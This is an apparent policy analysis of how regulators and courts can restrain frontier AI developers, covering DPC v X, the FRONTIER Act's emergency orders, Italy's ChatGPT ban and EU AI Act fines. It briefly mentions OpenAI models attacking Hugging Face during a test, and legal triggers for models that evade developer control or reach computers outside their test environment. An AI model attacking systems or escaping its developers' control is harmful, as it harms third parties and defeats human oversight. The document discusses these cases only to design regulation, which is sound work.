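In May 2024, X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok. The DPC regulates X's use of personal data for the whole European Union because the company's European base is in Dublin. On August 8, the DPC asked the Irish High Court to intervene, using its power under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time.

Section 134 lets the regulator go to court before it has finished an investigation. It has to believe that it must act urgently to protect people's rights. The text in the Irish Statute Book's *Circumstances in which application may be made to the High Court* provides two routes:

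- **With notice to the company.** The regulator applies through a shortened procedure. The judge can make any appropriate order, including one that suspends, restricts or prohibits the use of the data for a set time or until a stated event.
- **Without notice.** If only an immediate halt will protect people, the regulator can apply without the company present, on the basis of a sworn statement. The order lasts at most seven working days, and takes effect as soon as someone tells the company about it and produces a copy.

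Justice Reynolds accepted that the matter was urgent. She remarked that X seemed to have conceded that it needed extra privacy protections, but that it had introduced them months after it began using the data and had not given them to all users at once. X then undertook to suspend its use of the posts it had collected from European users between May 7 and August 1. On September 4 it agreed to make this undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

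The undertaking came too late to stop X from training on the data. The judge had noted that X was apparently using it to train the first version of Grok, and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced no promise from X to retrain or withdraw the model. The court never decided whether X had broken the law. On the day the case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance on the legal questions, which led to the board's opinion on AI models that December. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's training of Grok in April 2025.

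### Why the two cases ran so differently

| | Facebook in Canada | X in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct in dispute | Sharing data with apps, 2013–2015 | Training Grok on posts, from May 2024 |
| Time from first conduct to court application | More than six years | About three months |
| What the regulator wanted | A finding of violation and lasting changes | A halt to the use of certain data |
| Company's response | Contested the law and the evidence in three courts | Gave an undertaking |
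| Time from application to outcome | No final outcome after almost seven years | 27 days |
| Court rulings on whether the company broke the law | Two, with opposite results | None |

The Irish regulator acted while the data was still in use, and asked for an order a judge could grant without settling the whole dispute. Canada's commissioner completed a full investigation, waited nine months, and then had to prove every point again. Canadian law has no special procedure for urgent privacy cases like the one in Ireland's section 134.

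The companies also had different incentives to settle. Facebook had already stopped most apps from collecting friends' data, so delay did it little harm, and the federal court could not fine it. The case was worth fighting because a ruling on consent could affect its whole business. X gave up about 12 weeks of posts from one region and could continue to train Grok on other data. If it had fought and lost, it would have faced a public judgment against it and a possible fine from the regulator of up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

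That last difference makes the Irish case weaker evidence for the design. The DPC can issue orders and fines of its own, and X knew this when it gave the undertaking. But the procedure in section 134 depends on the judge's powers, so a legislature could give it to a regulator that cannot issue orders or fines itself. Such a regulator could probably get a hearing just as quickly, but a company might not agree to an undertaking as quickly.

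### What the judge could order

| Remedy | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Establishes publicly that the company broke the law | The company does not have to change anything |
| Injunction | Requires or forbids particular acts; disobedience is contempt of court | The judge has to describe the acts precisely |
| Civil penalty | Makes the company pay | The maximum may be far below what the company gained |
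| Approved undertaking | Turns the company's promise into a duty to the court | Other companies learn little about what the law requires |

A declaration is useful when companies disagree in good faith about what a new law means, since other developers can follow the court's answer. The regulator needs an injunction or an undertaking when a company is still selling a disputed model. A penalty is best for conduct that nobody can reverse, such as a late incident report.

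Canada's commissioner has recently asked for more specific orders than in the Facebook case. In 2025 he applied for a court order to make Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, delete personal information it had collected without valid consent, according to *2025 Wrapped* (Hung, 2026). In August 2026 he asked the Federal Court to make Google remove particular search results after the company refused his recommendations (Global News, *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*, 2026). A judge can tell whether Google has removed a search result much more easily than whether Facebook has taken "effective" measures to obtain consent, as the commissioner wanted.

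A promise to a regulator is much weaker than a promise to a court. Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), dated December 3, settles an investigation into how the company treats people who have lost access to their accounts. Meta agreed to use "reasonable efforts" to keep its commitments. If it fails, the commissioner may resume the investigation only after describing the problem in writing and giving the company 30 days to fix it. By contrast, X had promised a judge that it would stop using the posts, so it risked contempt of court as soon as it broke that promise.

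The judge also needs a way to find out whether the company has obeyed. When the US government settled its antitrust case against Microsoft in 2002, the court-approved terms created a committee of three technical experts who could inspect the company's source code and interview its staff. A judge could appoint a similar committee to check that a developer had kept a dangerous feature switched off. Its members would report to the court, so the company could not dismiss them over unwelcome findings.

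### Court referral in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, developers send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a false statement that the law forbids.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates a more specialized office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports, but the attorney general still brings the cases. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical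 harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended act lowers the maximums to $1 million and $3 million and drops the ban.

The amendments weakened the law but made it easier to enforce. A judge will rarely have to decide how much catastrophic risk is reasonable, and will mostly compare what a company did with what it published. The new office could make New York's referrals better than California's if it hires people who can recognize a violation in a technical report.

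The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required safeguards at that level in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied any violation. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not.

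A judge could decide what the framework required by asking how a reasonable outsider would have read it, much as the Canadian appeal judges read Facebook's policies. If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the judge would then need technical evidence on how long the model could work by itself. The dispute also exposes a problem with letting companies write their own rules, since a developer can rewrite an awkward promise before its next release if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Legislators could at least require judges to interpret ambiguities against the company that wrote the text.

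The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint. The office sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's account of the case focused on the attack on Hugging Face and other alleged losses of control. Those events are easier for the public to understand than a disputed sentence in a framework, and an attorney general with limited staff will prefer to pursue them. A specialist regulator could spend time on the disputed sentence before anything went wrong.

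An attorney general can sometimes win much larger sums under general consumer law. In October 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled consumers about privacy, and the company faced a bill of US$25 billion, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026). At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, California would have to prove 25,000 violations to reach that sum. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, which might fill the gap in SB 53. A developer would probably respond that legislators intended SB 53's penalty to be the only remedy.

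In any of these cases, the court could find the law itself unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could raise a similar objection to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. In Canada, Hung reports, an Alberta court ruled in 2025 that parts of the province's privacy law were unconstitutional as applied to Clearview AI. A regulator should choose its first court case carefully, because it might lose the statute if the case is weak.

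### How judges could handle technical disputes

Judges in AI cases will hear from experts the two sides have chosen and paid. American federal judges can also appoint their own expert, and Canada's Federal Court can call on an *assessor* to help it understand technical evidence. An independent expert would be especially useful on narrow questions. In the biology case, for instance, a statistician could tell the judge what 80 volunteers out of 300 can and cannot prove.

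The expert must not take over the judge's job. In 1997 the judge in an earlier Microsoft case appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, as a "special master" to examine the facts and propose legal conclusions. An appeals court canceled the appointment the next year because it gave him too much of the judge's role. Judges, like the EU, would also have difficulty finding experts without ties to the industry. Each side should see the expert's report and be able to question the expert in court.

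Some countries have courts or tribunals that include members with technical expertise. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal usually sits as a panel of three, where economists or accountants can join a senior lawyer, and Germany's patent court has judges with scientific training. A separate court for frontier AI would have almost no cases in most years, because there are so few developers. It would make more sense to give these cases to a small group of ordinary judges, who could gain experience with them, and to add two technical members from an approved list when a case needs them.

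Courts already have ways to examine secret evidence. In patent disputes, judges often let the other side's lawyers and experts read source code on a computer with no internet connection, under strict limits on copying. In the copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A model's weights are more dangerous to copy than most source code, so experts should test the model on the developer's machines while a neutral person controls the logs. The judge can publish the reasons for a decision and put the most sensitive details in a sealed annex.

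None of this helps if the company withholds the decisive record. A court can then draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. Judges are cautious about doing so. Manson refused to draw one against Facebook over documents that the company said were legally privileged. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them.

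Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. The maker can then try to prove otherwise. Those rules help injured people who sue for compensation, but a frontier AI law could create a similar presumption for cases brought by regulators. SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

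A regulator should benefit from the presumption only after it has asked for a specific record and a judge has rejected the company's reasons for refusing. Otherwise, officials could send impossibly broad requests and win by default. In the hypothetical complaint, if the developer refused to produce the results of tests it ran during the last six weeks of training, the judge would presume that the model had become better at cyberattacks. The law would also have to require developers to keep such results, or a company could avoid the presumption by never recording them.

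## Can the procedure keep pace with the release of new models?

Technical experts and presumptions about missing evidence help a judge reach the right decision, but the developer may have replaced the model by then. When Canada's privacy regulators published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI had already retired both. Some developers now release new models every few weeks.

### Release dates and case lengths

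Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google made it available to programmers, businesses and paying subscribers the same day (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). The table lists recent releases alongside the cases from earlier sections.

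| Event | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind releases four models | To November 18, 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic goes from Fable to Fable 5.2 | June to November 2026 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI goes from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra | February to November 2026 | About 9 months |
| X restricts Grok's image editing after the first government demand | January 2–14, 2026 | 12 days |
| Irish court case over Grok's training data | August 8 – September 4, 2024 | 27 days |
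| EEOC conciliation | Recent median | 53 days |
| The invented complaint about a skipped cyberattack test | March to November | 8 months |
| EEOC charge in the 1970s | Average | About 2 years |
| Canadian investigation of OpenAI | April 2023 to May 2026 | 37 months, without an order |
| British Columbia's order against Clearview AI, up to the appeal ruling | 2021 to February 2026 | More than 4 years |
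| Canadian complaint against Facebook | March 2018 to now | More than 8 years, without a final order |

The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI compare two named models and omit any released in between, so the true intervals may be shorter. At Google's autumn pace, a developer would release four or five more models during a 60-day conciliation.

The number of releases somewhat overstates the problem, because many new models are small upgrades. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, one point more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon. It improved more on price and speed, with each task costing about 17 percent less and taking about 40 percent less time. A finding about Carbon's safeguards might well apply to Neon too.

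But small upgrades add up. Suppose a law requires a new safety evaluation whenever a model gains five points over its immediate predecessor. After one evaluated model, a developer could release four more that each gain two points. None of them would require a new evaluation, even though the fourth would be eight points ahead of the evaluated model. The law should compare each new model with the last evaluated one.

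### Three clocks

Whether a case is too slow depends on three periods:

- **Release to harm.** This may be hours for a cyberattack, or many months for a biological weapon that someone still has to build.
- **Release to withdrawal.** OpenAI sold GPT-3.5 for about 20 months and GPT-4 for about 25.
- **Complaint to binding order.** In the invented complaint this took eight months.

An order can prevent a harm only if it comes before the harm, and it can change the disputed model only if the company still uses that model. A court can still punish the company later or settle what the law requires of its next model.

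Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each week that someone uses the model in the invented complaint to cause serious harm. Over the 35 weeks between the engineer's letter and the judge's order, the chance of such harm is about 30 percent. An interim order in the fourth week would cut that to about 4 percent, if it removed the danger completely. Real risks are less steady, and may be highest just after release, before the developer has found the gaps in its safeguards, or may rise as criminals learn what the model can do.

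### Danger before release and after publication of the weights

Harm can also come before release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described the attack as what would have been a string of white-collar felonies if a human had committed it. A developer's own staff may also use a model for months before customers see it. Powers that begin at release come too late for these cases, so a law should also cover training, testing and internal use.

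Published weights cause the opposite problem, because the danger can continue after the developer has lost control of the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, give copies to others, and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can take down its own copy but has no connection to the rest, and a court would have to find each person who held one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the developer cannot observe incidents involving these copies, so a duty to report incidents will miss many of them. Publishing weights is therefore the strongest case for requiring a regulator's decision before release.

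### Stopping is quick and deciding is slow

Switching off a model that runs only on the developer's computers is technically easy. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Almost all of the eight months in the hypothetical complaint went into deciding whether to change anything. The investigation took two months, the talks another two, and the court four. Some of this time protects the company from a mistaken order or the public from a bad settlement. A faster procedure has to decide some questions earlier, or allow provisional action and review it afterward.

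### Who gains when a deadline passes?

A fixed deadline seems the simplest way to speed up a regulator, but its effect depends heavily on the *default rule*, which determines what happens if nobody decides in time.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed a deadline set in law, whether for lack of staff, hardware or any other reason, the developer could release the model "without penalty". The blueprint does not say how long CAISI should have.

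Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. As a rough example, suppose five developers each submit a model every eight weeks, and one team needs four weeks to evaluate it. Three teams could keep up. If all five developers sped up to four models in seven weeks, they would submit 20 models in that time, and the three teams would finish about five. Some of the other 15 would be minor upgrades that did not need a new evaluation, but how many models went unevaluated would depend largely on how fast developers submitted them.

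The blueprint relies on public pressure where CAISI cannot block a release. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. A missed deadline weakens this pressure too, because an unfinished evaluation may have no findings to publish.

OpenAI has reason to worry that if a model had to wait until CAISI finished, a staff shortage could in effect ban it without any legislator having voted to. The blueprint also defends *iterative deployment*, in which a developer releases models in small steps and learns from each. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers is a legitimate aim, but suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests.

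| Default rule | Who gains from a missed deadline | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | The developer | It answers the evaluator's questions slowly |
| The model must wait | The developer's rivals | The evaluator has little reason to hurry |
| One short extension, then release | The developer, a little later | The evaluator takes the extension every time |
| A judge decides within days | Whoever has better evidence so far | The judge has to rule on an unfinished test |

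A law could combine these rules. The period should begin only when the evaluator has working access to the model and every document on a published list, and should pause while the evaluator waits for the developer to answer a question. Developers would then gain little by delaying. After one extension, a minor upgrade could go on sale, but a model would have to wait for a judge's ruling if it had already shown a dangerous ability in the developer's own tests or if the developer planned to publish its weights.

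### Standstills, triggers and automatic referral

Delay usually benefits the company because, as in the earlier inequality, its gain from refusing to comply grows every week. During a standstill that gain falls to almost nothing, so the company wants a quick decision. The regulator then has less reason to hurry, and a rival might file a complaint just to delay a competitor's launch.

Legislators could limit both problems by requiring written reasons, capping the standstill at perhaps three weeks, and allowing a second one on the same model only if new evidence appears. The regulator could often freeze only part of the release, as the judge did in the invented complaint. A standstill also needs a statutory basis, or it becomes the kind of unauthorized demand that Brito criticized.

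With a *pre-agreed trigger*, the developer and the regulator settle in advance what the developer will do if a particular event occurs. They might agree that if a model reaches any computer outside its test environment, the developer will stop the run at once, tell the regulator within 24 hours, and not restart until it has found and closed the route the model used. The developer can accept such a rule more calmly months ahead than when its most important training run is at stake.

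Triggers work best for events that leave a clear record, such as an unauthorized connection, and less well for judgments such as "a significant increase in capability", because the two sides would argue over whether the trigger had occurred. Triggers also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

*Automatic referral* deals with a different cause of delay, an official who never decides to go to court. When the conciliation period ends, the file goes to the judge automatically. But this sends weak cases to court too. The EEOC's lawyers rejected most of the charges they reviewed in 1975, and a regulator that sent such files to court would lose most of them. A better rule would send every unresolved case to court unless the regulator publishes its reasons for dropping it.

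Interim relief can be very fast if the law provides a special procedure, as the Irish case over Grok's training data showed. A judge who acts within days will have incomplete evidence and will sometimes be wrong, so the first order should expire soon unless the regulator returns with a stronger case. The regulator also needs some evidence to show the judge on the first day, so interim relief helps most after a good investigation or when the developer has reported the incident itself.

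### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed American proposal for a fast decision, would let an official act first and a court review the order later. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, days after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the bill follows the state laws. Developers would publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours and submit to audits. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could sue for an injunction and up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. In the earlier example, $1 million a day was too little to deter the company.

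Section 8 is different because it gives the Secretary of Commerce order-making power in emergencies. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, even if the developer had broken no rule. The ground is an *imminent catastrophic risk*, meaning a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

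- death or serious injury for more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The danger must also arise in one of three ways. The model could give help beyond what is publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

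The Secretary could begin by issuing a *provisional order* based on a preliminary judgment, without a finished technical assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The following timetable assumes that each side uses all the time it is allowed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
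| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after that hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order ends unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends unless the Secretary renews it |

A company that wants a quicker answer can request a hearing on the first day. The Secretary must then decide by day 31, and the provisional order ends seven days after the decision unless a final order replaces it. At the hearing the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.

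A *final order* lasts up to 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift any order once the company meets the order's conditions or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

If the Secretary fails to decide in time, the default rule favors the developer over the government. The provisional order ends on day 45, and a second order on the same matter requires materially different facts. However, the model may have been off the market for up to six weeks by the time the first order ends.

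Under the bill, an order against a model also covers any version the developer makes by modifying that model, and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings, unless the order says otherwise. A developer could not escape an order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. A new model built separately would need its own order.

### Can review by a court wait until later?

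The company could not challenge the Secretary's reasons in court until there was a final order. Before that, it could only argue that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. After the final order, it could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days and move as quickly as possible, but the bill sets no deadline for the judgment. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

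The Secretary, or an official who works for the Secretary, would hear the company's first appeal. The company could lose a model for more than six weeks before any judge examined the evidence, and the judge could then overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Denmark's consumer ombudsman, by contrast, had to take a temporary ban to court by the next working day.

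Legislators could keep most of the bill's speed and still use a court. A regulator without order-making power could apply to an on-call judge, who would issue a one-week order based on sworn evidence and hear the company before extending it. This would probably add hours, which matters little if the developer has already stopped the model. If an attack is under way and the developer refuses to stop the model, those hours could matter, and letting the Secretary act alone for two or three days would cover them.

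Violating an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison. In the earlier example, a daily fine of that size made defiance unprofitable. A very large developer might earn more than $10 million a day from a popular model, but its executives would still risk prison.

### What the emergency power would miss

The skipped test in the hypothetical complaint would not by itself justify an emergency order. The Secretary would need evidence that the model posed a catastrophic danger now, and the test might have provided that evidence. The regulator would still need to get the test done by ordinary means, through conciliation or a lawsuit.

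The bill's warning system also has gaps. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Smaller frontier developers would have no such verifier. Officials would have to review these developers' incident reports, but the bill sets no deadline for that review. It also doesn't say how soon the Secretary must respond to a referral, so the government could take weeks to start acting on a warning.

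The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A single route makes it clear who is responsible. But if the Secretary were slow to act, or friendly with the company, no other federal agency could step in on that ground.

Congress has moved faster than usual on the bill but more slowly than the developers. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models during tests. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the full House could vote in December. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy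 and Commerce Committee.

The bill's original version would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full text was not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one.

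### The cost of holding back a safe model

Any procedure that allows orders before the facts are clear will sometimes stop a safe model. If the developer loses $20 million a week in revenue, a 45-day order costs it about $129 million. The order is worth that cost if it reduces the chance of a disaster causing $1 billion in damage by at least 13 percentage points. For a $10 billion disaster, 1.3 points would be enough. This calculation leaves out deaths, which would favor the order, and any loss to users. The developer's lost revenue also overstates the loss to the public, because many customers can switch to another model for six weeks.

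Users would often lose little if a regulator held back a model. If a regulator had held back Neon in November, Google's customers could have kept using Carbon, which was slower and somewhat more expensive but nearly as capable. Holding back a model that was much better than any other at finding software flaws would do far more harm, because defenders would have to wait for it too.

Delay can also make people less safe. Suppose the current model answers 30 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, and its replacement would answer only 10. If users send 1,000 such requests a week, holding back the replacement for 45 days results in about 130 more dangerous answers. The new model may still be more dangerous if each of its answers is much more useful to an attacker. A regulator must therefore compare the new model with the one people will use in the meantime.

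The FRONTIER Act's rule on modified models could accidentally cause this kind of harm. Because an order covers retrained versions unless the order exempts them, it could keep a repaired model off the market along with the faulty one, and an order against development could prevent the company from making the repair. The bill lets the Secretary write narrower orders and requires every order to describe any corrective action that could end the danger. The Secretary should write every order so that the company can retrain and test the model in an isolated environment and release the repaired version as soon as an evaluator has checked it.

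## Would a regulator that can issue its own orders and fines do better?

A regulator with order-making power can restrict a model first and defend its decision in court later. Italy's privacy regulator did this to ChatGPT in 2023, days before Canada's privacy commissioner began investigating the same product over similar complaints. The two cases are the closest thing to a direct comparison between regulators with and without that power.

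### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also saw no legal basis for the mass collection of training data, objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and noted that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, but it blocked Italian users almost at once.

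On April 11 the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, and on April 28 OpenAI reopened the service. By then it had explained more clearly how it used personal data for training, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

This took 29 days in Italy, compared with 37 months in Canada, and the Italian changes came when ChatGPT was five months old. Both regulators obtained better notices and more control for users, but neither made OpenAI stop collecting training data from the public web.

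OpenAI probably moved so fast because it worried that other European regulators would copy Italy's order. Those regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT on April 13. Lost sales in Italy can hardly explain the speed, since the company later said that the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which would put that revenue below €1 million. A company might leave a small country rather than comply if no other regulators follow that country's lead.

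The Garante had much less success with its fine. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million penalty and told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision before a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The order had changed OpenAI's behavior because it applied while the company could still dispute it. The fine depended on the Garante's case holding up before a judge, so on penalties the Garante was in much the same position as a regulator that has to go to court.

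### What the European Commission can do

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- breaking a duty in the act;
- ignoring a request for information, or giving a false or incomplete answer;
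- refusing a measure that the Commission requested, such as a restriction on the model;
- refusing to let the Commission evaluate the model.

The same maximum fine applies to all four, so a company that hides a failed test risks as large a fine as one that never ran the test. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A maximum fine based on revenue suits large developers better than California's $1 million. In the earlier example, a company gained $20 million a week by not complying, or $520 million over 26 weeks. Because it had an even chance of losing in court and expected $100 million in damage to its reputation, the fine had to exceed $840 million to make waiting unprofitable. A maximum of 3% of revenue exceeds that amount only for companies with revenue above $28 billion. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum is $150 million, which it would gain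 back in less than eight weeks. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is therefore more important than the fine, because it ends the weekly gain.

Shortly before these powers took effect in August 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI and other groups wrote to the Commission's leaders, Soares reports, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". The groups argued that the whole system would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and warned it against neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

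Touzet argues that if the first few violations go unpunished, every developer will treat the 3 percent fine as theoretical. But Italy's experience is a reason to choose the first case carefully, since developers would draw much the same lesson from an annulled fine. The Commission began by requesting information, which it would need for a strong case anyway.

### Powers that officials leave unused

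The clearest recent example of a regulator that hesitated to use strong powers is the US Federal Reserve, which can order a bank to change its practices and can fine it. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on March 10, 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a critical account of its own work, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

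The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how it managed this risk, but they did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. Staff had begun drafting an agreement in August 2022 that would have made the bank deal with some of its other failings, but it was still a draft seven months later.

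Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions. No written policy required this. Most of the findings they did issue were warnings that carried no penalty in themselves. In practice, an agency with extensive formal powers had acted like one with only informal powers, and the delay was not caused by waiting for a court.

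Ayres and Braithwaite had noticed the same pattern in Australia's "benign big guns", and the EEOC seldom used its right to sue. Both kinds of regulator hesitate, but for different reasons. An agency that must go to court worries about losing at trial, while an official who can act alone worries about personally causing a bank run or shutting down a popular product by mistake.

Legislators can try to force officials to act. Since 1991, American law has required bank regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels. The rule didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the official measure of capital left out most of the losses on its bonds and the bank looked healthy. An AI law that required action at a certain test score would fail in the same way if the test missed the danger.

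### How often would an order be wrong?

Opponents of strong powers argue that nobody yet knows enough about AI to use such powers well. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that America would lose the race with China if Congress rushed to regulate, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

Even a competent regulator would make many mistakes. Suppose it examines 20 new models a year, one of which is dangerous. Suppose also that its tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. In an average year it would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones. If it issued an order for each, about two of every three orders would restrict a safe model.

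Now suppose that a judge hears both sides within days and lifts 80 percent of the mistaken orders, along with 10 percent of the correct ones. The share of mistaken orders among those still in force falls to about a third, but one in ten of the dangerous models that the regulator had stopped goes back on sale. Quick court review is therefore most valuable where dangerous models are rare and tests are crude, as may well be the case over the next few years.

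Italy provides a little evidence on the effects of a short interruption. Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. An early version of their study found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the order and then recovered. A later version, with more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. A similar order today would affect many more people, who rely on far more capable models.

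### Political misuse and retaliation

In June 2026 the Trump administration, with no AI statute to guide it, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had lifted the controls completely, though it reserved the right to reconsider.

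Five Democratic senators complained in August that this approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable". MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports their warning that customers might switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without explanation. The senators wanted Congress to write a public process for the government to follow when restricting models, and did not object to restriction itself.

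The episode supports both sides of the argument. An opponent of order-making power can point to an administration that restricted a company's most important products and dropped the restriction within weeks. A supporter can reply that presidents already have such powers in laws written for other purposes, and that a new statute could at least add grounds, deadlines and review by a judge. The reply works only if the new statute also closes off the older powers, because officials will otherwise use whichever route has the fewest conditions.

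Stronger powers also make a regulator more worth capturing. A developer that wins over an adviser may get a more favorable report, but winning over an official who can block models may give it an advantage over all its rivals.

European officials also have to consider how the United States will react. President Trump threatened retaliation over the Commission's fine against Google, and in December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country.

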